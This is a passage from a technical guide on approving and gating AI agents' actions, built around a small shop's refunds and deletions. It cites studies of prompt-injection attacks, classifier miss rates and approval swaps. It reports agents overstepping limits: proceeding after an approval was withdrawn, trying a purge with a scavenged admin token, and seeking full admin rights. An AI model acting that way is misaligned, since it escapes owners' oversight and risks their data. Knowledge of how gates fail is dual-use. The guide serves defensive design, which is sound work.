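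There are good reasons not to generalise from the 13.6%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers were working outside their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner looking at her own customer records. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous ones that the classifier got wrong in the stress test. The comparison covers only misses, so it doesn't show how many good commands either approver would have stopped.

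Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifier, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted-text attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so that result is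 due more to the models than to the approver. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is compatible with the experiment if the reviewer sees few requests and knows that each one matters. A person who reads two deletion batches a week is in a different position from a tester reviewing a fiftieth routine command.

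### Approving a plan or approving each step

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and most single commands deserve approval, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a danger. But a plan shows the agent's goal, which is hard to infer from one command, and lets the user make one decision instead of dozens.

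*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which the agent writes its plan as a list of plain-language steps and runs nothing until the user edits or accepts it. In the paper's example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might plan to search Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. No rule would catch this mistake, because searching Amazon is an allowed action.

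A plan can't include what the agent hasn't found out yet. The shop's owner might approve a plan to compensate everyone whose parcel arrived late, and the agent might then misread the courier's records and pick the wrong customers. In Magentic-UI, the user must approve any new plan, and certain actions need separate approval even within an approved plan. The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Never-irreversible actions, such as scrolling a page, run immediately, while always-irreversible ones, such as uploading a file, go to the user for approval. If an action is possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button, a model decides whether to ask the user.

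This division also suits the shop. The owner can judge the aim and the method from the plan, then look again at the few steps she couldn't undo. How the system releases destructive actions determines what an approval screen must show for those steps, and whether the approver can also see a command's observed effects, as in *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

### The dispute over learned gates

Designers disagree about whether a model should ever release an action. Bhattarai and Vu want deterministic code at the boundary, and Nguyen concludes that safety-critical agents require symbolic verification. Their side's strong argument against classifiers is that a classifier is usually a language model too, so someone who can mislead the agent can also try to mislead the classifier. A classifier's miss rate on known attacks also puts no limit on what a new attack might achieve, whereas an engineer can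 check fixed rules in full.

*Soteria* (2026) extends fixed checks from single calls to whole plans. It describes each tool by what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, then tests whether the agent's plan would break the policy or get stuck before the end. In a pilot of *VReAct* (2026), which pairs fixed checks with optional model judges, the fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections at no extra running cost. The pilot had only 47 runs and ten questions, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence.

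The argument for learned judgement is that nobody can list every acceptable action in advance for open-ended work. Whether a coding agent should delete a branch can depend on what the user meant by "clean up", and a rule can't work that out from the command. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that neither of the two main ways of representing a plan for checking allows both complete verification in advance and unrestricted planning. Anthropic also argues that many users would otherwise turn the permission checks off, and that a classifier that misses 17% is much better than no check. Anthropic's argument is persuasive for those users but less so for a team that could write the rules.

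Designers can resolve much of the dispute by separating the facts in a decision from the judgement. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the ticket number, the owner and the environment determined the correct answers, although the task the classifier failed at looked like judgement. A model could have interpreted the request, and code could then have refused any job that belonged to somebody else. A model should make the final decision only on questions that still need judgement, such as whether a letter is accurate and polite.

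People still disagree about how to approve irreversible actions in open-ended work, such as when a coding agent may need to change a live database. The case for deterministic checks is stronger here, because a classifier that misses one in ten dangerous commands is a poor last defence for data that nobody can recover. Anthropic's own advice on production systems supports this. If no rule can recognise the right command, a person should approve it or the agent shouldn't be able to run it.

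### A rule for choosing

Fixed rules alone are still enough when code can recognise a correct action and the shop can afford whatever they might miss. Everything else should pass the fixed rules first, and the choice of approver then depends on the cost of a mistake:

1. If the shop can afford a mistake, use a separate model, and send whatever it blocks to a person.
2. If the shop can't afford a mistake, use a person who sees few enough requests to read each one. A model may add a warning, but its approval should not replace hers. If she can't keep up, narrow the action or make it unavailable.

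The separate model should start a new conversation for each decision and receive the user's messages, the proposed call and facts that code has looked up, but not the agent's explanations. A model from another family is worth trying, though a weak one may be worse than a strong model similar to the agent's.

Four of the shop's operations can need an approver:

| Operation | Approver | Reason |
|---|---|---|
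| Send a free-text reply | Separate model, then a person for the replies it blocks | Replies are frequent, and one bad letter does limited harm |
| Cancel an order without the customer's confirmation | Nobody, until she confirms on a screen | A model would have to guess at her consent |
| Refund £400 | Person, after fixed rules | These refunds are rare, and a person can ask for photographs or call the customer |
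| Delete old records | Person, after fixed rules | The worst loss could close the shop |

Suppose the agent writes 60 free-text replies a day and three of them are bad. If the separate model misses 10% of the bad ones and blocks 5% of the good ones, it will send about six replies a day to the owner, and about half of those will be bad. She has a reason to read these carefully, which she wouldn't have with 60 replies that are nearly all fine. About two bad replies a week would still go out without her seeing them. She should also read a few randomly chosen replies that the model approved, because otherwise she can't tell if its miss rate rises.

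## Releasing destructive and irreversible actions

The shop's owner approves each batch of old customer records before the shop deletes it. Her approval protects the records only if she knows what the deletion will do and the software then does exactly that. A destructive action therefore needs a longer release procedure than a small refund:

1. Find the action's real effects, preferably by running it on a copy.
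2. Show those effects to the approver.
3. Bind the approval to the exact action and its effects.
4. Check at the moment of execution that nothing relevant has changed.
5. Carry the action out once, and confirm that it did what the approver accepted.
6. Keep a way back for as long as the shop might need one.

Suppose the shop removes customers who last ordered before 1 January 2020 and don't subscribe to the newsletter. The table shows what happens to one batch, using invented numbers.

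| Stage | Customers | Addresses | Orders | Gift vouchers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rehearsal, Monday | 412 | 655 | 1,038 | 9 | The owner rejects the batch because of the vouchers |
| Second rehearsal, Monday | 404 | 641 | 1,019 | 0 | The owner approves |
| Check at execution, Tuesday | 403 | 640 | 1,017 | 0 | The gate refuses because a customer has placed an order |
| Execution, Wednesday | 403 | 640 | 1,017 | 0 | The counts match a new approval, and the rows move to a holding area |
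| Restored on day 12 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | A customer needs her old receipts |
| Erased on day 30 | 402 | 639 | 1,014 | 0 | The holding area is empty |

### Finding the real effects

The deletion command names only the `customers` table, but the shop's database also removes whatever belongs to a deleted customer. On Monday, code restores the previous night's backup onto a separate machine with no network access and runs the command there. This rehearsal removes the customers' addresses and orders, as the owner expected, but also nine unspent gift vouchers, which nobody could have found by reading the command. An engineer excludes the eight customers who hold the vouchers and runs the rehearsal again. The rehearsal also confirms that the backup works.

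Shell commands can hide even more of what they do. *Shall We Approve?* (Singapore Management University, October 2026) describes Caper, a system for coding agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which first runs whatever commands the project's Makefile lists under "clean". In one workspace, this deletes a folder of build files that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's whole history. The command is identical in both, so an approver who sees only its text can't tell whether it is safe.

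Caper handles a command in five steps:

1. Software takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command in that container with the network switched off. It records changes to files, attempted connections and reads of sensitive files, and holds back the command's output.
3. Code condenses the recording into a short report, typically 0.9 kilobytes instead of 62.5. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
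4. A separate model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, the software keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, the software restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers compared Caper with six other systems on SABER, a benchmark of coding requests that can lead an agent to do damage, such as deleting data or leaking a password. Caper had harmful outcomes in 6.7% of the tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for each of the others and 19.7% with no approval. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Caper had harmful outcomes in 7.8% of these, compared with at least 35.3% for the others. Each of these tasks also has a version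 with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of those.

The low rate of false blocks depends on watching the command run. Without the report, the same approving model let harm through in 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model instead predicted the effects by reading the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A prediction can make an approver suspicious of dangerous tools without giving it much reason to trust safe ones.

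The fairest comparison is inside Claude Code, where the researchers replaced only auto mode's approval step and used the same approving model for both versions. On SABER, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with the original approval step and 10.0% with Caper. On the hidden-harm tasks, the figures were 62.7% and 6.9%. However, the researchers designed the hidden-harm tasks around the problem that Caper solves, and each system attempted each task only once. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper. Such an attacker could write a tool that detects the sandbox and does no harm there, or one that delays its damage until later.

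One of the six systems, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. An undo function is therefore a poor substitute for a gate if the agent that proposed the action has to decide when to undo it.

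### Effects outside the sandbox

Restoring a snapshot brings back the files inside the container, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment, because those changes are on other people's systems. Caper therefore blocks outgoing connections during the trial run and reports where the command tried to connect. If deleting a customer also triggered a farewell email, the shop's trial run would record 404 attempts to reach the mailing company, and no customer would receive an email.

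Blocking the network also limits what a rehearsal can reveal. A command that needs a response from a payment company will fail in the sandbox, and its later steps won't run. The researchers suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a made-up response, but the real company might respond differently. They also consider software package downloads safe because rolling back removes the downloaded files. Rolling back does remove those files, but the download request can carry data out, as the `ping` command did in the Claude Code incident.

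How much code can check depends on the system that receives the action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, distinguish three situations in their design for a checker called EffectMatch:

| The receiving system | What code can check | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Can hold a change until code confirms it | The complete result, before it becomes permanent | The shop's own database |
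| Can't hold a change, but accepts requests only through the shop's gateway and recognises repeats | The exact request beforehand, and the result afterwards | The payment company |
| Offers neither | The request beforehand, and whatever evidence turns up afterwards | A supplier's web form |

A deletion at the shop is in the first row, so every protection in this procedure can apply to it. Nobody can rehearse the payment of a £400 refund, so the first step is limited to building the exact request and looking up the order.

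### Showing the effects to the approver

After the second rehearsal, the owner's screen might show:

- the action: remove 404 of the shop's 61,200 customers from the production database, with 641 addresses and 1,019 orders, and nothing from any other table
- the rule: last order before 1 January 2020, no newsletter, no unspent voucher
- the ten customers closest to the cut-off date and ten more chosen at random
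- the timing: removal at 02:00 on Tuesday, with permanent erasure 30 days later

The screen includes the customers closest to the cut-off because a mistake in the date calculation would show up among them first. Code selected the records, and everything shown comes from the rehearsal and the database, so the screen needs no text from the agent.

For other actions too, the text on the screen should be generated from the requested action, not written by the agent, because a misled agent may describe what the user wanted while requesting something else.

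*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured the difference this makes with a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up). ASU runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control. It builds an approval card from the tool call, lists every recipient in the title, and puts the agent's explanation in a box labelled as untrusted. Fifteen current language models from nine companies acted as approvers. They judged 23 attacks, in which the action differed from the user's task, and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly unusual.

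| What the approving model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| ASU's card | 98% | 16% |

In one attack, the agent sent a report to the user's boss and also copied it to a stranger. Its description left out the copy, so no approver, however capable, could have detected the stranger from the description alone. All 15 models approved the action based on that description, but all 15 refused when they were given the card.

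Most of the false refusals occurred because the test used placeholders instead of the actual text of messages and files, and many models objected to sending a placeholder. Without those objections, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. The shop can avoid this problem by showing each letter exactly as the customer will read it.

Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated approvers and 15 real models, but no people. For a simulated approver that compared the action with the task, the card cut successful attacks from 54% to 3%. Another believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, so the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the rate to 5%. The real models decided almost identically with and without the explanation. Since some people probably trust a fluent explanation, it is safer to leave it out of approvals for destructive actions,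 or at least hide it until the approver asks for it.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in web browsers. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, they built the approval text from the form the browser was about to submit, instead of from the page or the model. Without the card, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With it, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed 78% of their legitimate tasks. The benchmark had only 24 scenarios and a simulated approver, so the zero success rate for attacks is uncertain.

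A clear card doesn't help if the approver stops reading it. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent that sent one request after another got a bad one approved 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests. Those figures depend on assumed rates of human error, but the weakness is plausible. An owner who normally sees two deletion batches a week should treat a sudden run of requests as a reason to stop the agent.

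### Binding the approval

When the owner presses "approve", the software has to record exactly what she approved. It can do this with a digest, a short code calculated from the data that changes if even one character of the data changes. The shop's digest would cover the name of the production database, the 404 customer numbers with a version number for each record, the expected count in every table, the permitted hour on Tuesday, and the 30-day holding period. It would also cover a number that makes the approval usable only once.

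In ASU, the approver's phone signs the digest, and the software then runs the copy of the call that it stored before asking for approval. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, the software refuses them. In the team's tests, attacks that swapped the action after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and never against ASU. Using a phone made no measurable difference compared with using a trustworthy screen on the agent's own machine, but the team didn't test what happens when that screen is tampered with.

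Many agent products tie approvals only loosely to the actions approved. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check this for eight approval mechanisms in common agent frameworks, and in four of them someone could change the action after it was approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the software then did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

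European payment law has required this kind of binding for years. When a customer pays online, the payment provider normally has to check her identity with a code. A directive requires the check to be tied to a specific amount and payee, as the European Banking Authority explains. Article 5 of a 2018 regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the provider to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and requires the code to be specific to both. A criminal who intercepts a code for paying £40 to a florist therefore can't use it to send £4,000 somewhere else.

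The rule for batches is even closer to the shop's deletion. Malta's central bank asked whether the code for a batch of payments had to cover every account, given that a batch can contain thousands. The EBA said it did, and that adding, removing or changing any account makes the code invalid. The same rule can apply to a list of 404 customers, since checking a digest takes no more effort for 404 records than for one.

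The EU is about to replace the directive. The European Parliament plans to vote on the new package on 14 December 2026, and most of it would not apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

### Rechecking at execution

At 02:00 on Tuesday, the gate compares the approval with the live database and finds that one of the 404 customers placed an order on Monday evening. She no longer counts as an old customer, so the gate rejects the whole batch. Code prepares a new list of 403, the owner approves it on Tuesday afternoon, and the job runs on Wednesday.

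Refusing 403 correct deletions because of one change is reasonable here, because a second look takes the owner a minute, the job can wait, and an unexpected change is sometimes the first sign of a larger fault. If the batch changed every day, her approval could sensibly allow customers to drop off the list, since deleting fewer records than she approved does no harm.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested this kind of check with a system called BSC-R. When code authorises an action, BSC-R issues a single-use "witness":

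τ = MAC*ₖ*(*a* ‖ π(*z*) ‖ *n*)

*a* is the exact action, *z* is the state of the system at authorisation, and π(*z*) is the set of facts from that state that justified the action. *n* is a number that BSC-R accepts only once, and ‖ joins items together. MAC*ₖ* is a seal calculated with a secret key *k*, which the agent doesn't have. Just before the action takes effect, BSC-R gathers the same facts again and checks that they are unchanged and still permit the action. It then marks *n* as used in the same step that carries out the action.

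Shu took 10,302 actions that agents had proposed on the AgentDojo benchmark. After BSC-R had authorised them, a separate program changed the circumstances of many, for instance by revoking the agent's authority or altering the target. That left 4,403 actions invalid and 5,899 still valid. Shu also tested weaker versions of the check:

| What the check at execution covers | Invalid actions executed | Valid actions executed |
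|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the only check came earlier | 4,403 of 4,403 | 5,899 of 5,899 |
| The action only | 2,665 of 4,403 | 5,899 of 5,899 |
| The state and authority only | 1,719 of 4,403 | 5,899 of 5,899 |
| Both | 0 of 4,403 | 5,899 of 5,899 |

The perfect score in the last row shows that the software works, but the test changed only facts that BSC-R had recorded. On a wider set of scenarios written by other researchers, BSC-R allowed all 700 legitimate actions but carried out invalid effects in 25% of the 2,560 attacks. Most of the successful attacks depended on facts it had not recorded, such as where a piece of data came from, who had signed an earlier stage, or whether the action had arrived by an unapproved route. A competing system stopped every attack, but its designers had written the scenarios.

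The hard part is therefore choosing which facts the code must check. Suppose the shop's accountant has asked the owner to keep one customer's orders because of a dispute, and the owner noted this in a spreadsheet. Code that doesn't read the spreadsheet will allow the deletion, however carefully it checks everything else. A designer should ask which facts would make the approver withdraw her approval, and make sure each one is stored where the gate can read it.

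A gate can also check too much and refuse valid actions. An early version of BSC-R did this because it required an internal identifier to stay the same, but another program sometimes regenerated that identifier without changing anyone's authority. The shop would have the same problem if a nightly job updated the version number of every customer record. Its digest should cover only the fields that matter to the deletion, such as the last order date and the newsletter setting.

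All the facts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose the owner approves Monday's list of 404 items, approves Tuesday's list of 403, and then withdraws the Tuesday approval. A careless gate might check whether any approval is still in force, which Monday's is, and separately check whether any approval matches the current list, which Tuesday's does. Both checks pass, even though the owner has not authorised this deletion. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling, and requires one complete approval to pass every test.

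The model can't be relied on to check that an approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose prompts stated the authorisation rule, then withdrew or changed the approval partway through. When they weren't told of the change, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked it up. When told in time, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models nearly always held back, but the two open-weight models did so less often. The approval can also change after the model's last turn and before the software acts, which gives the model no chance to react.

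An agent whose release is refused can still continue with an approved fallback. In 12 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission to publish to production without telling the agents. A gate that checked only the code's version let all 12 changes through, while one that also checked the approval blocked them all. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a staging site, which had its own approval and was the fallback named in their instructions. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average.

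### Carrying the action out once

On Wednesday, code opens a transaction, a group of database changes that either all take effect or none do. Inside it, the code marks the approval as used and moves the customers' rows from the live tables to a holding area. Before making this permanent, it counts what changed. The live tables have lost 403 customers, 640 addresses and 1,017 orders, the holding area has gained the same 2,060 rows, and no other table has changed. The numbers match the approval, so the code commits the transaction. If the machine crashes halfway through, the database restores the rows and the approval is still unused.

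EffectMatch makes the same comparison. In one example, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, but a database rule also creates a notification. The command reports success, and an ordinary check of the invoice would find nothing wrong. EffectMatch finds the extra row before the transaction commits and cancels both changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on three database tasks and planted extra rows, missing rows and wrong values in the results. Running the commands directly let all 27 faulty results through, as did an AgentSpec rule that checked only the text of the commands. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and kept all nine correct runs. This is convincing for a database whose engineer knows every way a change can spread, because the engineer has to specify which tables and automatic rules EffectMatch watches. If it can't account for some route, it doesn't run the command.

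EffectMatch locks the tables it watches until the transaction ends. A lock of a few seconds at 02:00 is harmless, but if the shop held the transaction open while the owner decided, customers might be unable to place orders. The shop therefore rehearses the command on a copy, asks her, and then runs it again.

A used approval also has to stay used after a restart. Kodathala and colleagues found that five agent frameworks recorded used approvals only in the agent's saved progress. When the researchers restored an earlier save, the same approval released the action a second time. The gate should therefore record used approvals in its own journal, which isn't rolled back with the agent.

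A single database transaction can't cover steps that happen outside the database. If the connection to the payment company fails during a £400 refund, EffectMatch records the outcome as unknown and, like LeanGuard, doesn't allow an automatic retry. It also blocks any later step that depends on the result, so the shop wouldn't email the customer that her money is on its way until it had looked up the refund by its duplicate key.

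### Keeping a way back

Four measures can limit the damage from a deletion that passes every check and still turns out to be wrong.

| Measure | What it can recover | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the action | Everything, because nothing has happened yet | Anything, once the delay has passed |
| Soft deletion, which hides records before erasing them | The exact records, within minutes | Business lost while they were hidden, or records already erased |
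| Isolated backup | The data as they were at the last backup, even if the live system is destroyed | Changes made since then |
| Compensating action | A roughly equivalent position, such as a refund for a wrong charge | The original state, or anything people have already read or done |

A delay is the only one of the four that works for every kind of action. The shop could hold each letter for ten minutes before sending it, which is enough time to notice a wrong name. But a delay helps only if somebody checks the waiting actions, so the software should show the owner what they are and when they will run. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay.

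Soft deletion is more useful when people discover a mistake because something is missing. On day 12, one of the 403 customers asks for the receipts for a lamp she bought in 2018. The owner restores her record, her address and her three orders without an engineer's help. On day 30, code erases the 402 customers, 639 addresses and 1,014 orders left in the holding area. The approval has to cover this step too, because it is the step that destroys the data. The shop keeps its nightly backups for 30 days, so they still contain the rows for another month.

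If a customer has asked the shop to erase her data, hiding it for a month may not satisfy her or the law. The owner should get advice on how long the shop may keep such records in the holding area and the backups.

Backups protect against faults that soft deletion can't, such as a program that wipes the holding area too. They work only if whatever deletes the data can't reach them. At PocketOS, the volume's backups disappeared with the volume. The account that runs deletions should have no access to the backups, and the gate should confirm that a recent backup exists before releasing a batch. Waghmare and Sufi apply a similar rule to any action that depends on a saved copy. If the software can't confirm the copy first, the action keeps the stricter class it would have had without one.

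Restoring old data can erase newer work, as in their test with the edited file, and the loss may be hard to see. In another test, an agent created a database table and another user later added a row to it. Removing the table also erased that row, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. The shop therefore restores individual customers' records where it can.

Once an action has reached somebody else, a compensating action may be the only remedy left. *POLAR* (2026) traces this idea to the Saga pattern, a 1987 database design that splits a long job into small steps, each paired with a step that counteracts it. If the job fails partway, software runs the counteracting steps in reverse order. The shop can follow a wrong cancellation with an apology and a new order, or a wrong charge with a refund. None of these restores the earlier situation, and each can fail or cause further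 trouble. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat compensation as a new action that needs its own approval.

POLAR works out the recovery steps and shows them to the approver before she decides. This is a good addition to an approval screen if somebody has tested the steps, because an untested plan may leave something out. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that marks the effects that can't be undone, so that the user doesn't mistake a partial undo for a full one.

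Many agent systems save checkpoints so that a long job can resume after a failure, but restoring a checkpoint can lead the agent to repeat an action. If the agent paid a supplier after the last checkpoint, restoring it erases the agent's record of the payment without reversing the payment, so the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews systems that avoid this by logging every effect they have already had outside the machine. One of them, Planarian, restores local data from snapshots and runs recorded compensating actions for remote changes. It can undo a remote change only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

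*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer could undo outside effects such as payments. A designer who buys an agent product should therefore assume that it can't undo anything outside its own files until someone has seen it do so.

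## Testing the division and revising it

Before the shop's owner relies on her rules, approvers and release procedure for deletions, she needs to measure how often they let a bad action through and how often they stop a good one. She also needs to repeat the measurements, because models, customers and tools change.

### Five measures

| Measure | How the shop counts it | What a bad figure may mean |
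|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions executed | Actions in the log that the rules or the owner would have refused | A gap in the rules, or a way around the gate |
| Acceptable actions blocked | Blocked proposals that the owner would have allowed | Rules that are too strict, or missing facts |
| Tasks completed | Customers whose request the agent settled | An agent that gives up after a denial |
| Time to approval | Time from request to decision | Hours suggest a queue, and two seconds suggest that nobody read it |
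| Approvers' refusals | Share of requests that an approver turns down | Near zero, either a very good agent or an inattentive approver |

A gate that denied everything would score perfectly on the first measure, since no forbidden action would run, but it would also block every acceptable action and help almost no customers. The read-only test of LeanGuard came close to this in travel, finance and law. Approval screens can have the same problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which compares ways of showing evidence to reviewers, does not count a screen as a success if it reduces unsafe approvals by making people reject everything.

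Charging for wrongful denials doesn't fully solve this. Chen included such a charge in a simulation of five customer-service requests, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would have scored best. Even then, the strictest budgets had the lowest average loss, at $13 a request, while releasing only a fifth of the agent's possible authority. A single combined score can hide that tradeoff. Hsu and colleagues keep the measures separate and set a minimum for each before testing starts. An agent that fails a safety minimum fails overall, however good its average.

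### A fixed suite

A test suite is a list of cases with known right answers that an engineer runs after every change. The most useful cases come in groups that share an operation but differ in whether it is allowed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guards this way in 50 scenarios, each with four authorisation contexts. At the shop, one group might consist of the same £38.50 refund proposed for the customer's own order, a stranger's order, an order the shop has already refunded, and one whose payment the customer's bank is reversing. Only the first should pass. A gate that reacts only to the word "refund" will treat all four the same way, so it will get at least one wrong.

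Hsu and colleagues would add difficult but legitimate requests, conflicting instructions, stale data, planted text, failed connections and slow handovers to a person to the tests. Real mistakes also make good test cases. Anthropic's test of auto mode included 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

The engineer should send forbidden calls directly to the gate as well as running the agent, because a well-behaved agent rarely tests the gate. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment with four coding agents in which the gate denied requests in only 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, an agent tried a "purge" function with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate denied it seven times. The attempts appeared in the gate's log but not in the target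 service's log. Without a gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 comparable runs, so the agents mostly stayed within their limits on their own, and the gate blocked the remaining attempts when it was present.

Fixed rules need only one run per case. The agent and any model approver need several, because their answers vary.

A test suite can also cause errors. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), the test software sent about 250 requests a second to a monitor that treated 60 a minute as suspicious, so the monitor flagged many harmless requests. If the shop's suite contained a hundred good refunds of £38.50, the £2,000 daily limit would block the last 49. The engineer should reset the running total between cases and test the limit separately.

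If people keep revising rules to pass a test suite, the rules may end up working only on that suite, so someone else should hold back some cases. When Apollo Research retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so every new run should include the old cases.

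### Replaying past proposals

Suppose the owner wants to raise the cap on automatic refunds from £50 to £100. An engineer can run the last three months of proposals through both the old and new rules, then list every decision that differs.

Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that does this for access to cloud services by people and programs. It replays up to 90 days of access attempts under both the current policy and the proposed one, then reports who would gain or lose access. It replays the attempts under the current policy instead of using the logged decisions because the policy may have changed during those 90 days.

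At the shop, the replay might find 310 refunds between £50 and £100, of which the owner approved 304 and refused 6. The new cap would have released all 310. If the six refused refunds averaged £70, the higher cap would have cost £420 and saved £465 in reviewing time, at £1.50 a review, which makes it barely worth doing. But if four of the six came from customers who had already had two refunds that month, also requiring fewer than two earlier refunds that month could stop those four and make the change worthwhile.

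Replaying a decision requires the facts as they stood when it was made. An order that was in the warehouse in May has since been delivered, so a rule that reads today's database would give a different answer. LeanGuard stores the facts with each call, which let Sankar and colleagues reproduce all 7,720 of its live decisions. Chen goes further and forbids the gate's code to read the computer's clock, so the code takes the time from the recorded inputs.

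The log may also omit some cases, as ninety days of spring orders would omit Christmas returns. Google Cloud's tool can't evaluate rules with conditions and marks the affected results as unknown, so an engineer should treat those results as possible changes.

### A trial without enforcement

After the replay, the new rule can run on live traffic without affecting it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how the company's gateway for agents does this. The gateway evaluates every request against both the trial rule and the rules in force, but enforces only the rules in force. It logs each time the trial rule matches and counts "decision flips", the requests where that rule would have changed the outcome.

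According to AWS, a sustained count of zero means enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. For a new prohibition, zero can also mean the rule fails to catch the requests it should, perhaps because a field name is misspelt. To check, the engineer should send a few forbidden requests to a test copy.

AWS tests each trial rule against the rules in force but not against other trial rules. If the owner tried the £100 cap together with a ban on third refunds, the count for the cap would include refunds that the ban would have stopped. It is easier to enforce the ban first and then try the cap.

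The same setting exists for the whole gate, where it switches off every rule, including those already in force. It is therefore a dangerous way to try out a shop's first gate. In a safer trial, the agent makes proposals, employees carry out the actions by hand, and the shop compares the gate's recorded decisions with what the employees did.

The agent never receives a new denial during a replay or a trial, so neither shows how it will react to one. The owner should therefore watch task completion closely in the first weeks of enforcement.

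### Planted requests for approvers

A low refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the approver would notice a bad request. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code changes written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. The paper's analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments favours habit over better code as the explanation for the rise.

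*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors and replays of near misses in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. When a planted case comes from the organization's own history, someone should first work out the right answer without time pressure.

The software must make a planted request harmless even if the approver accepts it. For the shop, an engineer could plant a deletion batch whose cut-off date is a year too late, or a £400 refund for an item that was never in the order. Some planted requests should have an error in the approval card itself, such as a wrong total, since an approver who trusts the card completely would miss a fault in the code that builds it.

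If the logs show that reviewers accept the agent's proposals reflexively, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as working without step-by-step approval, regardless of its settings. They also want safeguards against using the tests to punish staff, which seems wise because reviewers who fear punishment can protect themselves by refusing everything.

### Reviewing incidents and near misses

Some failures will still be unexpected. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An incident review that looks only at the model's mistake would miss these causes.

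For each incident at the shop, the engineer should trace the action from proposal to effect and find every point that could have stopped it. Perhaps nobody had listed the action, a rule accepted false information, or the owner approved a card that left out the vouchers. The engineer then fixes what failed and adds the case to the test suite.

Blocked proposals deserve the same attention, because they reveal risks before any damage is done and can become test cases. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of its own agents from killing processes across roughly two thousand computing units and deleting training jobs. In another case, the agent had to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

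### What a clean result can rule out

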